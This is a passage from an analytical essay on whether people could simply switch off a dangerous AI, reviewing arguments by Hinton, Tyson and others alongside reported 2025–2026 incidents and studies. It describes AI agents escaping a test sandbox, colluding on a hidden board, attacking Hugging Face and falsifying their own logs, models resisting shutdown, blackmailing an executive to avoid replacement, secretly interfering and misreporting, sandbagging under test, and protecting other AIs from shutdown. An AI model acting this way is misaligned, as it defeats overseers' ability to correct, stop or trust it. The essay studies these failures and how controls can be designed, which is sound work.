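
The box came up again in Tyson's conversation with Hinton, published on 28 February 2026. Tyson said he'd had "a little evolution". A few years earlier, he would have locked the box and stopped worrying. Then he imagined the AI telling him that it had found a cure for a sick relative and needed to get out to tell the doctors. He said he would let it out if the story was convincing, whether or not it was true.

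He presented this as his own thinking and didn't mention Harris's podcast. His 2018 account is better evidence of where the idea came from, since he gave it only two days after changing his mind. The cure is a better example than the banana because a real guard might have a dying child and want it desperately, although in Yudkowsky's games a promised cure could only be make-believe.

Tyson's imaginary guard makes an elementary mistake by letting the AI out of the box, since he could write the cure down and take it to the doctors himself. The danger would then be that the cure might do something the doctors didn't understand. Careful testing would help, but the guard would be under pressure to hurry.

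### Hinton's kindergarten

Hinton helped to develop the methods behind today's neural networks and received a Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. He told Tyson that he became really nervous at the beginning of 2023, when it occurred to him that digital intelligence might simply be better than the biological kind. His answer to the off-switch reply, collected from several parts of the conversation, runs like this:

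1. Companies build AI agents that can set themselves smaller goals on the way to finishing a task.
2. An agent that can reason sees that it will achieve nothing if it ceases to exist, so survival becomes one of its goals.
3. AI is already almost as good as a person at persuading and manipulating people, and it will soon be better.
4. A system much more intelligent than people will therefore be able to persuade them not to turn it off, even if all it can do is talk.

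The second step is Omohundro's and Russell's logical argument that a machine has to stay on to fetch the coffee. Hinton adds the empirical claim that present-day agents "very quickly develop" the goal of staying on. His AI can act on that goal by persuading people in conversation, without the button that Russell's robot needed to switch off the human.

Hinton asked Tyson to imagine working for a kindergarten class where the three-year-olds are in charge. An adult could take over by promising them free candy for a week in return for their votes. He also asked whether somebody could invade the US Capitol just by talking, and thought they clearly could, because they would only have to persuade some people that it was the right thing to do.

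The argument is weakest between its third and fourth steps. Being better than people at persuasion doesn't mean being able to persuade anyone of anything. Parents, for example, often can't persuade a three-year-old to go to bed. The children in Hinton's class have also had no warning, but the operators of an AI can agree in advance to ignore its pleas, or set a timer that cuts the power unless several people decide to extend it.

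The Capitol example has a different problem. A speaker who wants a crowd can address millions and needs only the few thousand who already half agree, but an AI trying to stay on has to convince the particular people who control its power supply. The example fits better if the AI can talk to the public, because it might then recruit supporters to pressure those people.

The number of people an AI must persuade depends on how the company arranges its controls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five guards can cut the power alone, and that the AI has an 80% chance of persuading any one of them not to. If their decisions are independent, it will persuade all five only about 33% of the time. A box that any of the five can open is much less secure, because even with only a 20% chance of persuading each guard, the AI will persuade at least one to open it about 67% of the time.

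Companies can make Hinton's fourth step less likely by letting many people stop a system and requiring several to agree before anyone releases it. However, five people with a switch will produce more false alarms than one, and these people won't be truly independent if they hear the same argument or answer to the same boss. The AI may not have to deceive anyone. Like the adult in Hinton's story, who really can hand out candy, it can offer real benefits, and people whose jobs depend on it will find their own reasons to keep it running.

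Hinton also challenged the assumption that people will notice the danger in time. He described what he calls the Volkswagen effect, after the carmaker whose software reduced emissions only during tests. An AI that senses it is being tested can "act dumb" to hide its abilities. The web page for the StarTalk episode, *The Origins of Artificial Intelligence with Geoffrey Hinton*, describes this as underperforming "to avoid being unplugged", though in the conversation Tyson's co-host Gary O'Reilly, rather than Hinton, made the connection with unplugging.

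O'Reilly later asked what was stopping AI systems from replicating themselves. Hinton first said "Nothing", then corrected himself, saying that they would need access to computers and "people are still in charge of that". He said they could make as many copies as they liked only once they controlled the data centres. This concession is important because it means the system in his argument still has to win people over while they can turn it off.

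### Tyson's treaty

Hinton was more optimistic and expected countries to cooperate against an AI takeover, because they would all lose by it. He thought that if the Chinese learned how to stop AI from ever wanting control, they would tell the Americans immediately. Tyson compared this to the fear of nuclear winter, though he worried about a leader who belonged to a death cult and didn't mind if everyone died.

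Sharing a safety method is easy because the country that shares it gives up very little. An agreement to stop is harder because each country might hope to gain by continuing in secret.

Less than three weeks after the podcast came out, Tyson called for an agreement of that kind. At the end of the 2026 debate, he said he had to agree with Soares. He wanted work on medicines and most other AI to continue, but he said the branch that would surpass all human intelligence "is lethal", that no one should build it, and that everyone should agree to this by treaty. He was hopeful because the prospect of mutual destruction had led the two sides in the Cold War to negotiate.

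Tyson's position was now far from his earlier one, that people could unplug or shoot an AI. If a treaty stops everyone from building a superintelligence, nobody has to find every copy of it or resist its arguments. Governments would still have to notice when a developer was getting close, give up the benefits, and act together. TechRadar's *That branch of AI is lethal* objects that AI is software, which tends to spread across borders. The objection is strong for models that already exist, but a treaty on building new ones could focus on the large data centres that developers need for training.

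The comparison with the Cold War is less comforting because everyone had seen what happened to Hiroshima, whereas Tyson's panel couldn't agree that there was a danger. Schmidt thought a superintelligence could be contained. Chris Callison-Burch, who teaches AI at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea of an AI that kills us all "speculative fiction". Tyson expected countries to negotiate as the dangers became "more and more real", but by then somebody might already have built the system.

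Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, was calm about AI risk for a reason other than the off switch. She said that AI is "still math at the bottom", and that a bigger neural network wouldn't start pursuing long-term goals unless engineers gave it other parts, such as a memory and a way to take actions. One reply on stage was that a house cat is just biochemistry and can't kill you, but that doesn't make tigers fake. Rush may be right about the engineering, but her point is less reassuring now that companies are adding those parts to build AI agents.

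### Nye, Booch and Obama

No later statement by Booch or Obama about switching off AI has been found. Their 2016 remarks are evidence of what they thought then, but not of their views on current systems.

Nye's case is less simple. In *Bill Nye the Science Guy says AI is causing more anxiety*, a *Fortune* profile of 7 June 2024, Fore and Suarez (2024) repeat his line about unplugging a murderous computer and add, in their own words, that "the same premise applies to today's fears of AI". They support this by saying that Nye told them many students know how people can wrangle AI and use it for good. The next quotation, about AI being a tool and not a monster, comes from Duncan Kane, an executive at Toshiba, which sponsors a science competition that Nye has long promoted.

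Nye was still calm about AI in the profile. He said people were "wound up and freaked out", and would do better once they learned what to expect from AI and used critical thinking to get it to do what they wanted. But Fore and Suarez don't quote him repeating the argument about the plug. He also told them that AI was going to be "part of our future one way or the other", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people can simply unplug it.

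## What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 says about the assumptions

When Schmidt asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a dangerous AI and start turning off the computers, nobody had a real case to check him against. There are now several from 2025 and 2026. Researchers told AI agents many thousands of times to stop in the middle of a job, the American government caused a company to withdraw its best models, and hundreds of agents broke into another company's computers although nobody had told them to.

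### Alarms that nobody understood

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in is the best evidence so far on whether people notice in time. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see their full abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat.

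OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents instead found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it.

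Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits monitoring software that uses AI to pick out suspicious events. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, about two and a half days after they got in, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. It announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on its own network on 19 July, and on 20 July it found evidence that the attackers were its own agents. They had first reached the internet 12 days before that, and their attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week.

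According to OpenAI's technical report, there had been earlier warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call team advised that nobody needed to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed several weaknesses and, as a side effect, wiped the message board. The managers in charge of the response didn't know the board existed. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

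People at OpenAI noticed warning signs several times over nearly two months, but those who could have stopped the agents didn't understand what the signs meant. Wiener had warned in 1960 that people might not know when to turn a machine off. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

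Some of the evidence is more favourable to the off-switch reply. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, it had a way to notice the behaviour but hadn't applied it to its own research. Hugging Face used AI tools to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The damage was also limited. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied some private data and code, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public.

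But two and a half days would be a long time if the attackers wanted to cause harm. The intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face afterwards improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a person within minutes on any day.

METR also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the examples it saw were small tests, and the agents were trying to fool the scoring program rather than people. But people use the same records to find out what agents have done, and a larger deception of this kind could delay that.

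OpenAI has since set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Software can react much faster than an on-call team, including at weekends. It would also replace the person whom Nye, Schmidt and Obama all imagined seeing the danger and pulling the plug. People would instead have to decide in advance what counts as severe, and OpenAI's staff misjudged that on 27 June even with the evidence in front of them.

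### Nine days to find every copy

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it could stop the agents, because the models directing them ran on its own hardware even though the agents had sent commands to outside computers. On 20 July the company stopped the active ExploitGym tests and blocked new ones. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything running on the family of models mainly responsible and locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it.

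On 29 July OpenAI found another version from the same family still running, with little traffic, and shut that down too. It had taken OpenAI nine days to find every running copy, even though it owned the models and controlled the computers, and nothing suggests that this last copy was hiding. Companies save many versions of a model during training, and different teams use them for different purposes. Better records could solve the problem of keeping track of them. But it would be much harder to find copies on other people's computers, or copies of a model that was trying to avoid discovery.

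The incident doesn't prove that AI can survive a shutdown. OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening, so nobody there tried to stop it. Hugging Face shut the agents out of its own systems, which isn't the same as switching them off. METR reports that many agents' runs ended around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator it had identified. It doesn't know why, but activity against Hugging Face fell sharply afterwards. The agents were trying to pass a test, and METR doesn't describe them resisting shutdown.

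Some agents, however, took on risky experiments for the benefit of the group. Others on the message board recruited them when they had little of their computing budget left. Several of the recruits crashed or ended their own runs in the process, while the rest of the group kept the information they had gained. They behaved like Pinker's bee, which supports his point that a system with goals need not protect itself, but the group carried on without them. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's network.

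METR's evidence also has limits. Its investigators agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The transcripts were enormous, so the investigators had to rely on AI to analyse most of them, though they say it is often unreliable.

### Telling an agent to stop

The newest and largest test of whether AI obeys a shutdown request is from October 2026. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents partway through programming jobs, then gave the recordings to seven current models to see what they would do next. The requests ranged from "Stop now, please" to a notice that the agent had nearly used up its budget. Each model could check whether a request really came from its operator by using a digital signature. There were 63,000 trials, covering every combination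 of the seven models, 150 jobs, six requests and ten points of interruption.

The models failed to comply in about 2% of trials. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on a set of tasks called Terminal-Bench 2. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each failed in at most 0.3% of trials on any of the three sets. On the most realistic set, which used recordings of real developers at work, four of the seven models complied in all of their 3,000 trials.

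Results were worse when the models could not check who had sent the request. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, to see whether an outsider could stop them. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Didn't comply with a real request, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Obeyed a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
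| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, the models that most readily obeyed their operators were also the easiest for an impostor to stop. A company whose AI runs a power grid wouldn't want it to stop whenever a file contained a request to do so. Some of what looks like disobedience is therefore sensible caution, and the check removed most of it. In Terminal-Bench 2, the most common reason the models gave for carrying on was that the request seemed suspicious.

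But caution doesn't explain everything, because about 61% of the noncompliant responses in the recordings of real developers came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish the job first. The budget warning told Kimi to stop at once, but Kimi treated it as a reason to hurry and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

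The off-switch reply is about cutting an agent's power, which people can still do when the agent ignores a request to stop. The trials measured how far people can rely on an agent to stop itself. Stopping it this way is more convenient and lets it leave its work in good order. Another limit, which Biyani and colleagues point out, is that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never sending a request.

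### The dispute over unfinished maths problems

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran the experiment that made shutdown resistance famous. It gave models a chance to interfere with the off switch itself. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to get each new one. Partway through, a message warned them that the next use of the command would start a program that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer the later problems.

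OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. According to Ukrainian News, eight of the thirteen models tested prevented the shutdown at least once in 1,000 attempts, and six still did so when explicitly told to allow it.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a less alarming explanation, which is that the models had conflicting instructions, to solve all the problems and to let the machine shut down, and nobody had told them which mattered more. The researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything other than immediate compliance with the shutdown as a failure, even just looking at files. By this strict standard, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When warned that it must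 allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%.

The researchers then told Gemini clearly that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and explained how to comply. Compliance rose to 100% in 1,000 runs. It stayed at 100% when they added that they would wipe Gemini and replace it with a newer model, which ought to have provoked any instinct for survival. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. All three models always complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished their problems.

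This is good evidence that the models weren't pursuing survival for its own sake. It doesn't prove that clear instructions always work, because zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might reappear in more runs or in a modified test. Gemini also often treated the shutdown message as a possible part of a puzzle, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to how it would respond to a threat it treated as real.

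Palisade repeated its experiment with stronger wording. One version told the models they must allow the shutdown even if they hadn't finished, and that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* reports that the clearer wording reduced resistance but often didn't eliminate it. By Thorstad's account, this wording cut Grok 4's resistance rate to 2%. According to TRT World, the models also resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again, and Palisade admitted it had no robust explanation.

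A Palisade researcher later said that the two teams largely agreed. He wrote that Palisade had never claimed the models wanted to survive, and that he too thought something like a drive to finish the task caused most of the resistance. He added that finding a prompt that removes the behaviour can't settle the matter, because people who search enough can find one that suppresses almost any particular behaviour.

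One reader of Google DeepMind's post argued that a model that blocks a shutdown to finish its maths problems is doing exactly what theorists had predicted, since it protects itself as a means to a goal. One of the post's authors replied that a model can see that a shutdown would interrupt a particular job without having a general tendency to preserve itself. He considered such a tendency plausible but thought this experiment provided no evidence for it.

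On the off switch, the reader's argument is stronger. Russell's coffee robot has no general drive to survive either, yet it disables its switch. But the author's distinction matters for the remedy. If resistance comes from a conflict between instructions, developers can reduce it by writing clearer ones and training models to put shutdown first. A general tendency to resist across tasks would be much harder to remove.

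Thorstad thinks the results are weak evidence about catastrophes. No one would have been harmed if a model had kept solving maths problems, and one model, Grok 4, accounted for most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions. An AI that ignores a shutdown to finish maths problems might accept one if continuing would kill people. That depends on whether it puts people's safety ahead of its task, which an experiment with maths problems can't show.

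### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of what it calls agentic misalignment put human welfare in conflict with an AI's task. In the main scenario, Anthropic gave each model the role of Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, with the goal of promoting American interests. Alex read in the company's emails that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon with a system that had different goals. It also read that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the models to use this information.

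Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies 100 times each. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. A few models rarely did it, including GPT-4o at 15% and Qwen3-235B at 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did it with the original prompt, but did in 12% of runs after Anthropic changed the prompt slightly.

In another version, the company's goals matched the model's, and the replacement was a better system with the same priorities. Some models still resorted to blackmail, even though the replacement would have carried on the work. This is evidence against the view that resistance comes only from conflicting goals.

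The setting was deliberately artificial. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way to avoid the shutdown, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was unreachable. In a real company, an assistant would have more people to appeal to and would rarely find proof of an affair minutes before being shut down. Anthropic said that it knew of no such behaviour in real use. The rates therefore show what these models could do when blackmail looked like their only option, but can't be used to estimate how often they would do it in a real office.

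Models might behave better or worse in real life than in such a story. When Anthropic asked Claude to decide first whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more often in the runs where it stated that the situation was real. Either way, the study weakens the idea that a machine confined to words can't do anything to prevent a shutdown. Hinton expected an AI to talk people out of using the switch by being more persuasive than they were, but an AI with a secret and an email account can attempt blackmail without being that persuasive.

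*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress with newer models on the original blackmail scenarios, and tests for other failures. In one simulation, an AI lab had overruled an agent's objections to an experiment, and the agent had to decide whether to let it go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials, 11 times in secret. In one of these, it reported that the experimental run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked precise questions.

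Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 acted in secret, in one of its 20 runs. Most of the rest sometimes stepped in without permission but told the team afterward. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, because they had searched for scenarios that produced failures and had developed this one mainly on two of the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The simulation wasn't about shutdown, but if a lab can't trust an agent's report that it has carried out an order, it also can't rely on the agent's report that it has stopped.

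### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

People also have to be willing to use the switch. The American government tested this on a large scale in June 2026, though it feared that rival countries would misuse AI models, not that machines would escape control. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees.

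The letter didn't order Anthropic to turn anything off, but the company couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It announced this the same day, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic would restore worldwide access to Fable 5 the next day.

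So a leading AI company can withdraw its best products within hours and do without them for almost three weeks. This is real evidence against the claim that companies would never accept such a loss. But customers could still use Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models, so the withdrawal was much less disruptive than shutting down a system that runs a country's economy, the case Minsky imagined.

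The withdrawal also tested only the obedience of Anthropic, which controlled the servers and chose to comply with the law. Nobody had to overcome an AI that was trying to stay available, so the withdrawal is no evidence that people could stop one that was. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could bring the models back as soon as the government allowed it.

OpenAI's behaviour that summer was less consistent. It delayed the release of its next model, Astra, after the Hugging Face attack. Yet its staff decided against stopping the ExploitGym run on 27 June, even though the company would have lost only some test results. They didn't think the problem was serious enough to justify even that small loss, and they don't seem to have been protecting profits.

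### When no single company can stop it

The Commerce Department needed to write to only one company because anybody who wanted to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had to go through Anthropic. When a model's weights are openly released, no single company controls access to it. Hugging Face, for example, first tried to analyse its attackers' commands with commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker and blocked the requests. So it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, on its own computers. If the developer had withdrawn GLM-5.2 that week, Hugging Face's copy would have kept working.

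This was useful to Hugging Face, and it would be equally useful to someone with worse intentions. Qwen 3.8 27B, the model that complied least often in the October trials, is also open-weight. Its roughly 27 billion weights would take up 13.5 gigabytes at half a byte each, which is small enough for a good gaming computer. Each owner can still turn off their own computer, but a recall would require every owner to cooperate, and nobody has a list of them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* concludes that once someone has trained a dangerous system, rules about training come too late, so governments have to concentrate on the computers that run it.

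Small open models are much less dangerous than the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open ones, will soon be about as capable as its own were in July. A similar attack might then come from copies of a model that no single company controls.

Governments would then need a way to stop an AI that had spread around the world, without waiting for every owner to act. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three extreme measures that one country could in principle take alone and at short notice. They show how drastic an off switch would have to be if people can't act together.

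RAND analysed three ways to stop a rogue AI and found none of them reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). It also warned of catastrophic side effects. The first option is to explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids over a huge area. An American test in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away. But another country might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate. The second is to shut down the whole internet. Doing so completely would be nearly impossible, and the attempt would devastate the economy. The third is to release a specialised "tool AI" to hunt down the rogue one.

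The tool AI, which resembles LeCun's second machine, would not cut off electricity to hospitals. But its makers would need to be sure that it would attack the right target and then stop. It might also try to protect the AI it was meant to shut down. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which seven models were given a task that would lead to another AI being shut down. All seven acted to protect the other AI, in some cases by deceiving people or disabling the shutdown. These were general-purpose models in an artificial setting, and a narrow program built to find and delete files might not behave this way. Still, anyone who plans to use one AI to switch off another should first test whether it would protect its target.

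Even countries that wanted to cooperate would need to know who they were acting against. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played the president's national security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a central problem for any international response. Hugging Face had the same problem in July. Although it and OpenAI are both American companies and both wanted to solve the case, they took three days after their first contact to realise that they were probably investigating the same attack.

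## The dispute of late 2026: Trump, Gates, Huang and the kill-switch bills

In September 2026 the off-switch reply returned to the news when President Trump used it. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and the researcher Jacob Coxon had then resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Coxon wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026).

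On Saturday 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like OpenAI's "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that a slower pace would be worth the drawbacks. He said companies would need the government's help with international coordination even to slow down, whereas Schmidt had imagined in 2016 that people would simply start turning off the computers.

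### Trump and the little gear

Trump had given his answer ten days before Amodei's essay, in a 2 September interview with Bev Turner of the British channel GB News (Roll Call transcript, *Bev Turner of GB News Interviews Donald Trump*, 2026). Turner asked whether he was concerned about the future with AI, and he said "No." A couple of minutes later she described the worst case, in which machines think for themselves and turn against humanity, and asked whether there were guardrails. Trump replied, "It's going to be fine. We'll always have something to stop them, right?" He added that "we'll have a little gear", mentioned a robot he didn't like, and then talked about how much better off robots would make everyone.

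The published versions differ slightly. Raw Story's *'So striking'* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "a little gear, boom", and Axios also quotes the "boom", but the word is missing from the transcript. He probably did say it, since the transcript has other errors, such as attributing to Turner a line about "stupid leaders" that is plainly Trump's. All the versions include the gear, and both fuller ones include the claim that people will always have something to stop the machines.

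"Always" makes this claim as broad as Booch's, since it covers every machine anyone will ever build. Booch at least argued that a dangerous AI would be too large to hide and would have no control over the physical world. Trump's only support was a comparison with television, which people had expected to put the movies out of business. The comparison is fair for jobs and industries, which he and Turner had just been discussing. But since nobody ever had to stop a television, it has no bearing on whether people can stop a machine.

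His example also assumes that the danger is easy to see, so that someone watching a robot would know to stop it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no bodies to watch, and when a monitoring tool raised an alert about them in June, the on-call team decided that the test could continue. A gear would not have helped, because the team didn't think it needed to stop them.

Less than two minutes before he mentioned the gear, Trump had praised his policy on electricity for data centres: "We let them create their own energy. That's a big deal." A data centre with its own generators keeps running when the public grid goes down, so a government or power company can't stop it by cutting off the grid supply. Staff at the site can still shut it down, and so can whoever delivers the fuel, by withholding it. But Nye's argument that somebody has to shovel the coal is weaker if that person works for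 the company that wants to keep the computers on.

David Pakman, a liberal commentator, responded to the clip by saying that Trump "might not know anything about AI". According to Raw Story, he said the answer "would be funny if we were talking about robot vacuums", but that Trump was explaining how humanity would keep control of potentially superhuman machines. Greiner was talking about robot vacuums when she recommended hitting an unruly one, which was sound advice for a Roomba.

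Pakman's complaint that Trump was ignorant doesn't show that Trump's answer was wrong, since people can be right by luck. Pakman was also urging his audience to take power away from Trump, seven weeks before the midterm elections. His better argument was that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build these systems, were asking for independent evaluations and stronger safeguards. If a little gear were available, the companies' engineers ought to know about it. Pakman conceded that the companies' requests might be self-serving, for example because rules that a rich company can afford may keep out smaller competitors.

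### The president as guardrail

On Monday 14 September, Trump responded to the technology executives in a series of social media posts. He wrote that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and called himself the "Hoax Buster". He also wrote that the only control or guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. As evidence, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, ABC News reports.

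Unlike the argument about the gear, this one relies on a person with the authority to give orders. Some evidence supports it, because the government had caused Anthropic to withdraw its two best models that June. A president who can do that with a letter has something like an off switch for any American company that keeps its models on its own servers.

However, the switch would then be only as reliable as the president. He would have to learn of the danger in time, believe it, and be willing to damage an industry he considered vital. A president who has called the danger a hoax is less likely to believe a report that it has arrived, and officials may hesitate to bring him one. The arrangement also ends with his term. Trump told Turner that people would "always" have something to stop the machines, but the Constitution limits a president to two elected terms, and he could not guarantee that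 every successor would be strong and smart.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason to distrust Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk, who had all asked for more government oversight. It could equally be a reason to believe them, since people rarely exaggerate the dangers of their own product when doing so would hurt their business. If the rules would really hurt the companies, as Trump claimed, it makes little sense to suspect them of asking for the rules out of greed.

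Two weeks later, Trump's position shifted to treating the AI companies themselves as the guardrail. On 29 September he hosted the heads of the largest ones for lunch, then spoke to reporters with several of them beside him. Raw Story's *Trump baffles with 'tremendous' claim after existential warning about AI* (2026) reports that he called for "tremendous self-regulation".

A reporter asked whether the accord the guests had signed was binding in any way. "I think it's morally binding, yeah," Trump said, according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). Another reporter asked who should be accountable when an AI agent commits a crime such as hacking. Trump answered that the technology was now called SI, for "Super Intelligence", and that the change was official.

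A moral commitment among these companies has some value. Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI all spoke at the event, so most of the Americans who would have to act together in an emergency were in one place. Five companies can watch one another much more easily than fifty can. But the accord would come under strain when it was needed, because a company would lose customers within a week of suspending its best model and might lose nothing by breaking its promise until somebody found out. The accord also didn't cover foreign developers or anyone running a downloaded model at home.

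Trump probably meant the new name as praise, and he didn't define it technically. Taken literally, though, it makes his earlier reassurance harder to defend, because a superintelligence might anticipate an attempt to stop it. That is why Russell and Bostrom thought a switch would not be enough.

In the same week, *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that Trump abruptly ended a press session when a reporter began to challenge his earlier statement that rogue AI was a hoax. He gave no answer, so it is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind about the risk or only about what to say to the executives. He had never been entirely consistent, since on the day of the "hoax" posts he also said that people would have to go ahead with AI "prudently".

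### Huang's condition

Trump made the remark about prudence on the phone with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI. Huang was on a recorded panel at the time and put the president on speaker. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump told the audience (Nair 2026, *'Robots Will Not Be Taking Over'*). He suggested that opposition to AI might come from "political people" or from China, and called data centres the oil of the next 20 or 25 years. Huang agreed and praised Trump's grasp of the subject.

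Huang has put the chance of doom at zero. He has also said that laboratories that cannot control their systems should shut down. That second statement is about a company's responsibility for a dangerous product. Although it resembles the off-switch reply, it doesn't imply that anyone could stop an AI that had already escaped.

The two statements are consistent if Huang believes that every laboratory would notice it was losing control and would then close. The chance of doom would then be zero because somebody would always turn off the machines in time, and he would be giving the off-switch reply. If he thinks doom is impossible for some other reason, the rule about laboratories only concerns smaller accidents.

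Huang's rule is harder to apply than it sounds. OpenAI lost control of its agents in July without knowing it. A strict reading of the rule would have required the company to close, while a generous one would count it as having regained control by the end of the month and let it carry on. A laboratory judging its own case will prefer the generous reading, and it will also be the first to know about any evidence others would need to disagree.

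A worried company that leaves the field may not reduce the danger either. Its customers will go to a competitor, which might be more careless, and its researchers will look for jobs there. So Huang's rule makes people safer only if it applies to every laboratory at once. Some authority would then have to enforce it, and the rule would begin to resemble the regulation that Trump was complaining about.

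An estimate of zero is also odd because no evidence can change it. Suppose someone thinks the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand, then sees an incident that is 20 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, their estimate should rise to about 2%. Someone who starts at exactly zero stays there however many such incidents occur. Huang may have meant only "very small", as people usually do when they say there's no chance of something. But even a very small chance of everyone dying would justify some precautions, as Bengio showed with arithmetic in his argument with LeCun.

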